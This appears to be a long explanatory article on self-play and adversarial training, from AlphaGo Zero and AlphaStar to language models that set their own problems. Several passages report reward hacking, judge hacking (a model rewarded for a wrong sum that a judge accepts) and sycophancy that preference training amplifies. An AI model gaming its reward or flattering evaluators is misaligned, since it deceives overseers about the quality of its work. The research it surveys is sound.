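# Self-play and adversarial games in AI training: gains beyond human level, and their risks

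## What are self-play and adversarial training?

Self-play trains an AI system with an opponent or partner that is the system itself, an earlier version of it, or a model trained alongside it. Adversarial training here means the wider practice of having a model learn from other models that work against it, such as rivals that try to win, critics that look for its mistakes, and detectors that try to catch its fakes. DeepMind's board-game program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without studying human games. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) traces the popularity of self-play to AlphaZero and its predecessor, AlphaGo.

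Researchers have since applied the idea to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Search Self-play* (2025) describes the usual form, in which one model plays several roles, the rules of a game score the outcome, and the scores are used to update the model. The rules of Go determine who has won, but a person or another model has to judge an essay or a piece of medical advice, and may get it wrong.

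### How a language model learns from scores

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Its developers then usually train it to imitate good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning follows, and trains the model on its own outputs. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, summarizes it as a repeated cycle of sampling several answers to each question and adjusting the model to make the correct ones more likely.

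*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning models, gives a full recipe. The model writes 16 answers to each question, a program scores them, and each answer then receives an "advantage":

advantage = (its score − the group's average score) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable, within limits on how far one step may move the model. The model doesn't need to be shown a solution, but it must sometimes produce one. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the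 question. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 per cent of the time.

The score can come from an exact checker, a procedure that decides success by rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the common ones: the proof language Lean, tests that run a program, and the win or loss at the end of a game. Reinforcement learning that uses such scores or known answers is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that comes from *Tulu 3* (2024).

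Otherwise, the score comes from a judge, a person or model that decides who wins and can be wrong. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a model's own judgment as the reward, which is cheaper and applies to almost any task.

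### Why human teaching might set a ceiling

A model that learns by copying worked solutions has no obvious reason to find better ones. *DeepSeek-R1* makes the stronger claim that human examples cap performance and keep a model from exploring ways of reasoning that people do not use. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, write more generally that in mathematics, coding and science the knowledge available from human data is "rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*). *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) points out that even a model that learns by trial and error depends on people to supply problems, which are limited in both number and difficulty.

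The case is plausible, but an improvement under reinforcement learning does not prove that a model has passed the ceiling. Lambert describes an "elicitation" view, in which later training mostly draws out abilities that the model already acquired from human text, though he thinks this is likely to hold only for lighter training. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example from two small models trained on school mathematics with correct answers as the reward. After 50 steps, their randomly sampled answers were right more often, but mainly because the samples had converged on the answer each model was already most likely to give. By 150 steps, the larger model had made a real gain of about 5 percentage points, while Wang detected no such gain in the smaller one.

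Human ratings also have problems, the most obvious being that the rater may not be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) expect this to begin with systems only slightly better than people, whose errors a human supervisor would miss and therefore reward.

Raters' preferences can also increase sycophancy, which means giving an evaluator, whether a person or a model, the answer it favours at the expense of accuracy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an idealised account of how this happens. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard the training pushes, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief half the time before this training,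 and raters' preferences give agreement one more unit of reward than correction. With β = 1, the odds of agreement rise from 1 to about 2.7, and the rate rises from 50 to 73 per cent. A model that never agreed before training would be unaffected, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero.

That last point bears on an ongoing dispute. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) presents evidence that sycophancy arises mainly in the earlier stages, when the model learns from text and from example answers, and that preference training plays a secondary role. The two findings conflict less than their titles do, because preference training can only amplify sycophancy that is already there.

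Sycophancy is one form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. Reward hacking that exploits a judge's errors or biases is called judge hacking. In an example from Wang, a word problem has three children drawing 5, 8 and 28 pictures and asks for the total. The model in training laid out every step correctly but gave the sum as 31 instead of 41, and a judge several times its size accepted the answer. The model had learned to satisfy the judge, and how much this hurt accuracy depended a good deal on the judge. In one of Wang's runs, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 57 to 91 per cent over 150 training steps, while the share of correct answers on the same problems fell from 33 to 25 per cent. With the strongest judge, acceptance rose from 47 to 58 per cent and accuracy did not change.

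Exact checkers are harder to exploit than learned reward models, but they can still be exploited. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that a program can pass every test and still be wrong if the tests leave gaps. DeepSeek still chose rules over learned reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had seen reward hacking with the learned models in long training runs.

### Zero-sum games, minimax and equilibrium

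An opponent might supply hard problems or reliable ratings if people cannot supply enough of them. Game theory has terms to describe what such a contest rewards.

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Games whose rewards add up to some other constant behave the same way. For example, Kenton and colleagues give one player a reward r between 0 and 1 and the other 1 − r. Subtracting a half from each reward makes the sum zero without changing either player's incentives. A player following the minimax rule chooses the strategy whose worst case is least bad. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves, if players may randomise, the most that one player can guarantee equals the least to which the other can hold them. When both players follow the minimax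 rule in such a game, their strategies therefore form an equilibrium.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how this works. Score a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, and suppose your opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. If you always answer with paper, you win half the rounds and lose a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25. The opponent's leaning towards rock has cost them 0.25 a round. More generally, let the opponent play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities R, P and S. Your average scores are then:

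- for paper, R − S
- for scissors, P − R
- for rock, S − P

These three numbers always add up to zero, so unless all of them are zero, at least one is positive and you can profit from it. They are all zero only when R, P and S are equal, so the equilibrium is to play each move one third of the time. A player who does this breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who plays rock every time.

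Unlike the calculating player, a simple learner might always adopt the best response to the last strategy of its opponent, which is its own previous version. If it starts with rock, the next version plays paper, the next scissors, and the next rock again. Every version beats the one before it, so a chart of results against the latest opponent would show a win every time, even though the fourth version is identical to the first. The learner never settles on playing each move one third of the time. Slowing it down does not necessarily help. *Periodic attractor in the discrete time best-response dynamics…* (2019) proves that a population whose members switch to the best response in discrete steps also ends in a repeating cycle. A longer memory does help. Under a rule called fictitious play, each player responds to the average of everything the opponent has played so far, and the overall frequencies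 of their moves approach the equilibrium.

Simple self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, relies on strength being transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) shows that any symmetric zero-sum game between trained agents can be split into a transitive part, where a single rating for each agent predicts the result, and a cyclic part like rock-paper-scissors. In the transitive part, self-play has an advantage over practice against a fixed opponent, because an agent soon stops learning from a much weaker opponent, but a copy is always about as good as the agent itself. Where the cyclic part dominates, an agent can improve against one rival while getting worse against another.

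### Four ways to arrange the contest

Work on language models uses four main arrangements, which differ in what earns a reward and in who decides.

| Arrangement | What earns a reward | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric play | Beating a copy of oneself at the same game | The rules of the game |
| Problem-setter and solver | For the solver, correct answers; for the setter, tasks that stretch the solver | Usually an exact checker, sometimes a judge |
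| Generator and discriminator | For the generator, output that passes as good or real; for the discriminator, telling good from bad or real from fake | The discriminator scores the generator; known labels score the discriminator |
| Debaters and judge | Winning the verdict | A judge, human or model |

If the problem-setter were rewarded only when the solver failed, its best strategy would be to pose impossible tasks, from which the solver learns nothing. The two roles therefore have to cooperate a little as well as compete, so the game is often not strictly zero-sum.

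The generator's opponent also scores its output. The best-known example is the generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from photographs. Balduzzi and colleagues classify it as a zero-sum game but leave it out of their theory because the two networks perform different tasks. *Hallucination Self-Play* applies a similar pairing to false statements. A generator learns to produce them, a detector learns to catch them, and the detector's outputs are used to train the generator.

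Debate is a game in which models argue over an answer before a judge, whose verdict sets their rewards. In the version that Kenton and colleagues trained, an answerer solves a mathematics problem and a critic, the same underlying model with different instructions, attacks the solution. A weaker model acts as judge and votes eight times on whether the answer is right. If six votes favour the answerer, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The reward does not depend on a known correct answer, so debate could in principle work where no exact checker exists, but it can also reward both players for exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

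### Three senses of "beyond human"

People who say that self-play could take AI beyond the human level may mean quite different things, and one possible meaning is learning without human data. AlphaZero learned without any human games. DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1-Zero, only partly did without human data. It learned to reason without human-written solutions to copy, but it was built on a model trained on a great deal of human text, and it practised on questions with known answers.

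Learning without human data does not guarantee that a program will outperform the best people. A program could teach itself chess from nothing and still play badly. Outperforming the average person is also a lower standard. During training, R1-Zero's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. That is well above the average human entrant's score, but it does not show that R1-Zero is better than the best entrants or professional mathematicians.

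The remaining sense is going beyond what people can check, which is different from outstanding ability. A Go program may play moves that no professional understands, but any beginner who knows the rules can confirm that it won. Lean can likewise confirm a proof too long for anyone to read. The difficulty arises when the work is too hard for people to evaluate and no exact checker exists. Nobody could then tell whether training had succeeded, so researchers study substitutes for these cases. Kenton and colleagues used a weaker model in place of the human judge and chose mathematics problems with known answers. They did not use those answers to reward the debaters, only to measure how often the judge was fooled.

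## How did self-play surpass people at board games, and does the argument carry over?

Programs have learned games from their own play since the 1950s, when Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that improved its evaluation of positions by playing against itself. In 1992, an IBM neural network called TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing against versions of itself, according to DeepMind's article *AlphaStar* (2019). Programs took far longer to master Go. It has about 10^170 legal positions and roughly 250 possible moves at each turn, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), and nobody managed to write a good formula for evaluating its positions, as programmers had for chess.

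DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from 30 million positions in expert human games, then improved by self-play. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. A year later DeepMind dropped the human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves and learned by self-play. AlphaZero then extended the method to chess and shogi.

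### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network, which takes a board position and returns a set of move probabilities, p, and a value, v. The value forecasts the result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The network's weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

Before each move the program runs a tree search, 1,600 simulated lines of play that take about 0.4 seconds in all. Each simulation begins at the current position and keeps following the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value that the search has found for the move so far, and U is a bonus for moves it has neglected:

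U = k × P × √(visits to the position) ÷ (1 + visits to the move)

Here P is the network's probability for the move and k is a constant. Suppose the search has gone through a position 100 times. Move A has a probability of 0.5 and 80 visits, and move B has a probability of 0.1 and 4 visits. With k = 1, A's bonus is about 0.06 and B's is 0.20, so the search will try B next unless A's average value is more than 0.14 higher. When a simulation reaches a position new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the search includes that value in the average for each move that led there.

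The number of visits to each move then gives a second set of move probabilities, π. These usually favour much stronger moves than p does, because the search has looked at what happens next. The program plays both sides this way until the game ends and the rules name a winner, recorded as z = +1 or −1. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the winner. If v was 0.2 and the player lost, this term is 1.2², or 1.44. The second term pulls the network's probabilities towards those of the search. If the network gave two moves 0.5 each and the search gave them 0.8 and 0.2, this term is 0.69. It falls to its minimum of 0.50 when the two sets of probabilities match. The last term keeps the weights, θ, small.

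The network learns to predict what the search had to work out, and the next search finds even better moves because it starts from better predictions. Two safeguards help prevent this loop from reinforcing mistakes. A new version has to win more than 55 per cent of 400 games against the best version so far before it generates any training games, and random noise in the search gives every move some chance of being tried. But z, the game's result, is the only part of the loss that comes from outside the program's own estimates. Without it, the network's and the search's estimates could match and both be wrong.

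In its first run AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games. It reached 5,185 on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. The version that beat Lee Sedol was rated 3,739, and AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, was rated 4,858. AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over Master implies that it would win about 87 per cent of their games, and it won 89 in a match of 100. Much of this strength came from looking ahead during play, since the network alone, choosing its most probable move, was rated only 3,055.

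The best evidence on whether learning from human examples limits a system's skill comes from a side experiment in which the same team trained an identical network to predict the moves of strong human players. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. The victory over Master is a less clean comparison because Master used hand-designed features as well as starting from human games.

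AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later favored variants that nobody had known. But it was slow to learn to handle ladders, long capturing sequences that people are taught in their first lessons. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo, a later program of the same type, often mishandled them too. So a program can be far better than any person overall and still be weak at something elementary.

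### What made it work

Silver and colleagues describe their method as most directly suited to "zero-sum games of perfect information", in which both players can see the whole position. Four features of Go largely explain why the method worked there.

- The rules are exact. The program knew every legal move and its result, so its lookahead contained no mistakes about what would happen, only about who was ahead.
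- Simulation costs almost nothing. The three-day run averaged about 19 complete games a second, and a bad move harmed nobody.
- Every finished game has a clear winner. Even here DeepMind had to choose a scoring system that a machine could apply, because the usual human conventions are not well defined if play stops before the boundaries are settled.
- There are two players with opposed interests. A single value serves both, and whatever makes the opponent stronger makes the test harder.

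The list also shows that the program trained "without human knowledge" still had a perfect description of the game, though it needed no human opinions about good play.

### When a condition fails: StarCraft II

Like the board games, StarCraft II, a video game in which two players build economies and armies in real time, has a clear winner and players with opposed interests. But it lacks perfect information, because players see only what their own units can see. An agent also has about 10^26 possible actions at each step and makes thousands of choices before it learns who won. Strategies can beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

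To deal with the circles, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues replaced simple self-play with a league of agents in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The main agents, which are trained to beat all the others, play 35 per cent of their games against current agents and most of the rest against stored past versions, with more games against those they struggle to beat. An opponent that the agent beats with probability x is chosen with a weight of (1 − x)^p, where a higher p favours hard opponents more strongly. With p = 2, an agent that beats three opponents 90, 50 and 20 per cent of the time will meet them in about 1, 28 and 71 per cent of the games chosen this way.

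The league also contains exploiters, which are agents trained to find faults in other agents. Some train only against the current main agents, and others train against the whole league. The training process periodically resets them so that they look for new weaknesses. An exploiter can be useful for finding faults even if its strategy would lose badly to any sensible opponent.

Tests on a simplified version of the game show why ordinary win rates can mislead. Agents trained by plain self-play reached an Elo rating of 1,519, almost the same as the 1,540 reached by agents that also practised against past opponents. But the plain self-play agents had forgotten more. Their win rate against the past version they did worst against averaged 46 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent for agents that kept playing old opponents. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating to 1,824.

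The size of the game also made new strategies hard to discover. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it tries aircraft, and random experiments are very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed to use aircraft well. AlphaStar therefore began by imitating people, using 971,000 recorded games. This alone put it above 84 per cent of players. During the later reinforcement learning, it received rewards for following strategies sampled from human games and a penalty for drifting too far from human-like choices. In the simplified tests, an agent with no human data reached a rating of 149, while the easiest opponent built into the game was rated 418.

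After 44 days of league training, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players on the official server, with limits on its speed that a professional player had approved. This was a lower standard than AlphaGo Zero met, and AlphaStar depended on examples of human play, which AlphaGo Zero did not need. Vinyals and colleagues kept AlphaStar's identity hidden during the games, and they note that their evaluation did not measure how far an opponent could exploit it by playing it repeatedly.

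### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, which learns by self-play in broadly the same way as AlphaZero. They trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This program made only legal moves, and it could query KataGo's network to predict replies but could not see the network's weights.

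The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to end the game early under the computer scoring rules. When the researchers blocked that trick, a second attacker found a deeper fault, a tendency to misjudge the safety of large groups of stones that form a loop. This attacker trained with about 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute and won 97.3 per cent of games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations a move, at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. In a typical loss, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and falls only when it is about to lose the group.

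The attacker plays Go poorly enough that amateurs beat it, yet it beats a program that beats professionals. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier argument that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, so such circles should mostly disappear at the top. Their result is a large exception. A person can use the attack too. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

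KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of its practice games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions typical of the attack. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but with further training it found variations that worked. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. In one, they alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

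| Defence | Defender's simulations per move | Wins for a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| None | 10 million | 72% |
| Practice on attack positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice on attack positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

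The attackers had different amounts of training, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences, and the figure for 10 million simulations comes from only 50 games. The rows do show that more lookahead and more practice helped but did not remove the fault. After the nine rounds, another fresh attacker needed less than 5 per cent of the defender's training budget to win 81 per cent of games when the defender used 512 simulations a move, but it won only 4 per cent when the defender used 4,096. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against one known attack takes few resources. An attacker that can adapt is much harder to defend against, even though people easily handle the variations once someone explains the idea.

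### Why beating yourself is not enough

Game theorists measure this weakness as exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent can average against a player than the game's minimax value. It was 0.25 a round for the player in the previous section who chose rock half the time. A similar calculation for KataGo gives about 0.95, where the maximum is 1. If the two sides take Black equally often, the value of the game is zero by symmetry. With a win worth 1 and a loss −1, an attacker that wins 97.3 per cent of games then averages 0.973 − 0.027.

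An equilibrium strategy would have an exploitability of zero, and idealised forms of self-play approach such a strategy. But AlphaGo Zero's loss, like KataGo's, adds up errors only over positions that arise in its own games. If a type of position rarely arises, the network receives almost no correction for misjudging it. Playing a copy makes this worse, because the copy misjudges the same positions and nothing leads it to steer the game towards them. A high win rate against the copy therefore doesn't show how well the player would handle those positions.

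KataGo's developer gives much the same explanation for the fault in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of the later experiments. Looped groups are rare in self-play, the possible fights around them vary enormously, and what the network learns from ordinary fights does not transfer well enough. Each attacker finds one or two of the many gaps and keeps exploiting them. This explanation fits the evidence, but the experiments do not prove it. The vision transformer's defeat shows that convolutional networks are not the cause, which leaves self-play as a likely one, though Tseng and colleagues say deep learning in general could also be the cause.

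Better training games might close the gaps. Wang and colleagues suggest training against populations of varied opponents, as in AlphaStar's league, or using algorithms that aim directly for an equilibrium, which have worked in poker and the board game Stratego. Neither team tried these on KataGo. Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be unusually fragile, but Go should be a favourable case because an attacker can only place stones or pass, the program is far more skilled than any person, and every mistake eventually affects the score.

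### Does the recipe generalise?

Some researchers still want to take the method beyond games. Silver and Sutton accept that agents such as AlphaZero never moved from closed problems with one precisely defined reward to open-ended problems with many vague rewards. Language models did, but in their view the field then gave up agents' valuable ability to discover knowledge for themselves. In a lecture reported in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), Sutton said that AI needs a source of data that comes from experience and keeps changing.

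Silver and Sutton propose rewarding an agent for the consequences of its actions, which they call a grounded reward. An expert who reads a cake recipe and marks it out of ten is prejudging it, and an agent trained on such marks cannot discover a recipe that the expert would wrongly dismiss. Someone who eats the cake can report how it tasted. Silver and Sutton list many other possible sources of grounded reward, including exam results, heart rate, profits and carbon dioxide levels.

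Their main example of success is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a form a computer can check. It began with about 100,000 human proofs, generated a hundred million more by trial and error, and was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that the method can work outside board games. But formal proof still resembles a board game in having exact rules, easy practice and a clear test of success, even though there is no opponent. The example suggests that a reliable checker matters more than an opponent, so it offers little help with problems that have no such checker.

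For those, Silver and Sutton sketch a reward that is itself a neural network. If a user asks to become fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's later satisfaction would correct its choices. The measurements come from the world, but a fallible model determines which of them count. An educational assistant rewarded for exam results could raise them by drilling pupils on likely questions. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) connects this danger to AlphaGo's Move 37, which went against centuries of accepted practice and helped to beat Lee Sedol. The same search for high reward that finds moves without human precedent also leads to reward hacking when the reward is badly written. This can't happen in Go, because the reward is for winning by the rules, which is the whole aim.

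Silver has since left DeepMind to found the company Ineffable Intelligence. A blog post, *Era of Experience* (2026), put its first funding round at around a billion dollars in March 2026, reportedly the largest seed round by any European start-up. The sum shows investors take the idea seriously, but it isn't evidence that it works.

In *Language Games as the Pathway to Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Wen, Wan and Zhang (2025) worry that a model retrained on its own selected output will mostly be trained on what it already knows. They define this "data reproduction trap" as a state in which the training data barely change between rounds, with a measure of the distance between successive rounds staying below a small threshold. Ordinary self-play does poorly in their comparison of possible routes to superhuman intelligence because its rules confine it to one kind of problem. They propose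 instead that models converse in changing roles, such as teacher, student and critic, under several rewards at once and with rules that evolve.

The diagnosis is sensible, but the definition measures whether the data changes, not whether the learner improves. The rock-paper-scissors learner that went round in circles would never count as trapped, because it produces different data every round, even though it learns nothing. A player who had settled on the equilibrium would count as trapped. Wen and colleagues also want rewards for creativity and ethical conduct, which no exact checker can supply. Their paper is a position paper, and its ratings of the different routes are their own judgments.

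Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, doubts that competition is the right way to train AI. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said self-play had interested him because it could create models using computing power and no data. But he now thinks the old form of self-play, in which agents compete, is "too narrow" because it develops only "negotiation, conflict, certain social skills, strategizing, that kind of stuff".

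This is an experienced researcher's opinion, and he offered no experiment to support it, but it fits what happened in the games. AlphaGo Zero could learn about Go by trying to beat a copy of itself because everything worth knowing about the game affects who wins. Two negotiators competing with each other would learn chemistry or medicine only where it helped one beat the other. The objection is weaker against Silver and Sutton than it may appear, because they call for learning from experience, which doesn't require an opponent. It also doesn't obviously apply to a model that sets itself mathematics problems and has a program check the answers. It applies more directly to negotiation games such as Diplomacy, where the narrow skills can include deceiving people.

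However, Sutskever told Patel that self-play "did find a home, but just in a different form". His examples were debate, prover-verifier training, in which one model writes a solution and another checks it, and model judges with an incentive to find mistakes. He called these related adversarial setups and acknowledged that they are not exactly self-play. They can be used on subjects that can't be scored the way Go is, because a critic can attack an argument about anything. But where there is no exact checker, the judge's verdict replaces z, the game result, in AlphaGo Zero's loss, and judge hacking becomes possible.

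## Can a language model improve on problems it sets itself?

Every game of Go produces new positions to practise on, but a language model that learns mathematics or programming by reinforcement learning needs a stock of problems, and people have written most of them. Several research groups have tried to remove this dependence on human-written problems by training a model both to set problems and to solve them. This requires a source of correct answers to new problems, and a way to keep the model from setting tasks that are trivial, impossible or all alike.

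### Small programs as problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, get the answers from the interpreter that runs programs in the language Python. One model plays both roles. As setter it writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output, so the model can pose a question without knowing the answer. Suppose the program returns the second-largest number in a list and the input is 4, 9, 7. The output is 7. The solver's task then takes one of three forms:

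- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and has to predict the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and has to find an input that fits. Python runs the program on whatever the solver suggests, so 7, 8 is as good an answer as 4, 9, 7.
- In induction, it sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write the program. Python also tests the result on pairs that the solver hasn't seen, which catches programs that merely memorise the examples.

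Before a task enters training, Python checks that its program runs, uses no packages from a list of risky ones and gives the same output when run twice. The process began from a single example, a function that returns its input unchanged. For each new program, the setter's prompt includes a few earlier ones and an instruction to produce something different.

The setter's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

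- if s is 0 or 1, the reward is 0
- otherwise, the reward is 1 − s

Suppose the solver makes eight attempts at a task. The setter's reward is 0 if every attempt fails, 0.75 if two succeed, and 0.25 if six succeed. The reward is also 0 if all eight succeed, because the solver has nothing left to learn from the task. An invalid task gives the setter a reward of −1.

Under this formula, the setter gets the highest average reward from tasks that the solver gets right about one time in four. If the solver's true probability of success is p, the setter's average reward over eight attempts is (1 − p) − (1 − p)^8, where the second term accounts for the times when all eight fail and the setter gets nothing. This average peaks at 0.65 when p is about 0.26. The reward is highest when only one attempt succeeds, but a task with p = 0.02 averages only 0.13 because the solver usually fails all eight.

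Zhao and colleagues applied the method to Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, an Alibaba programming model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They tested it on three sets of coding problems and six sets of mathematics problems. Its overall average rose from 40.2 to 50.4 per cent. The best rival model, trained on 57,000 human-written mathematics problems, scored 48.6 per cent.

That comparison makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the rival started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B. When Zhao and colleagues also started from the general version, training on self-set problems raised the average from 39.8 to 46.8, below the rival's score. On mathematics alone, the best model trained on human-written problems scored 45.8, and the self-taught Coder model scored 39.1. Some of the tests are also small. On the 2024 AIME, the Coder model rose from 6.7 to 20 per cent by answering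 six of the 30 questions correctly instead of two.

The Coder model's average in mathematics rose by 15.2 points, although it had practised only on programs. Two models that started from the same Coder version and practised on human-written coding problems gained 3.6 and 4.6 points in mathematics.

### A majority vote in place of a checker

Python can't say whether the answer to a word problem is right. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use the solver's own majority answer instead. They make two copies of one model and train them in turn, one as setter and one as solver. The setter writes mathematics questions, the solver answers each of them ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label, meaning the answer that training treats as correct. If p is the share of the ten answers that match the label, the setter's reward is

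r = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

less a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. A question on which five of the ten answers match the label earns 1 before the penalty. Seven matching answers earn 0.6, and a unanimous vote earns nothing. The setter then writes 8,000 questions, and those with between three and seven matching answers go into the solver's training. The solver earns 1 for giving the majority answer and 0 for anything else.

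Here p measures agreement, whereas s in Absolute Zero measures correctness. If six of the ten answers share a mistake, the mistake becomes the label and training discourages any right answers. The vote is therefore not an exact check, but training on it can still help, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another while right ones agree. Huang and colleagues sampled questions from each round and treated the answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as correct. By the third round the labels were right 63 per cent of the time, while no version of the solver scored above 50.5 per cent on the same questions. Training the solver to match the vote therefore moves it, on balance, towards better answers.

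But the labels got worse as the questions got harder. Their accuracy, measured against GPT-4o's answers, fell from 79 per cent in the first round to 69 in the second and 63 in the third. Measured against answers from Google's Gemini, it fell from 71 to 56 to 49 per cent. Either reference model can be wrong, so the downward trend is more reliable than the exact percentages. When Huang and colleagues had a single model play both roles, only 33 per cent of its labels were right by the third round. They suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

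Three rounds of training raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a later and smaller Alibaba model, from 42.6 to 49.9 per cent on seven mathematics tests and from 26.3 to 31.2 on three tests of general reasoning. (The paper's abstract gives gains of 6.49 and 7.54 points, which do not match these results from its tables.) Absolute Zero reached 46.4 and 29.3 starting from the same model. Training on human-labelled mathematics problems gave an average of about 50.6 on the mathematics tests, so training on self-made questions did nearly as well, even though many of their labels were wrong. After the third round, the solver's scores began to fall.

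### Planting bugs in real software

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) argues that self-play with no outside data can't teach a model anything beyond the rules of its environment and what it already knows. The paper compares such a model to a person alone with a Python interpreter, who could learn every detail of the language but could not work out what the world's software does. The paper's own method, Self-play SWE-RL, gives the model real software projects to work on.

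One model again plays both roles. As setter, it explores a project, works out how to run its tests, and damages the code by deleting parts of it or undoing past changes. It also removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. Automatic checks confirm that the tests passed before the change and fail after it, and that every damaged file contributes to the failure. As solver, the model gets the damaged project and the tests that the setter removed or weakened, and has to make the code pass them. Before scoring a repair, the system restores the original test files so the solver can't pass by editing them. It also deletes the project's history so the solver can't look up the old code. A failed repair can become a new, more complicated bug for the solver to fix.

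The setter's reward is −1 for an invalid bug, −0.8 for one that the solver always or never fixes, and 1 − 1.8s otherwise, where s is the fraction of the solver's attempts that succeed. Apart from the penalty for invalid bugs, this is Absolute Zero's reward multiplied by 1.8, with 0.8 subtracted, so the ideal difficulty is the same.

The starting model was CWM-sft, a 32-billion-parameter coding model from Meta that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. Self-play raised its score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. For comparison, Wei and colleagues also trained the starting model on the same projects using human-written issue descriptions and matching tests. The self-play model scored higher than this version on both benchmarks throughout training. Because the standard error on SWE-bench Verified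 is around 2 points, the lead's persistence is better evidence than its size at any one moment.

This is a fairer test than Absolute Zero's, because the two methods used the same starting model, projects and training settings. It still favoured the human data in one respect, because the benchmarks describe each issue in English and the self-taught model had practised only on bugs specified by tests.

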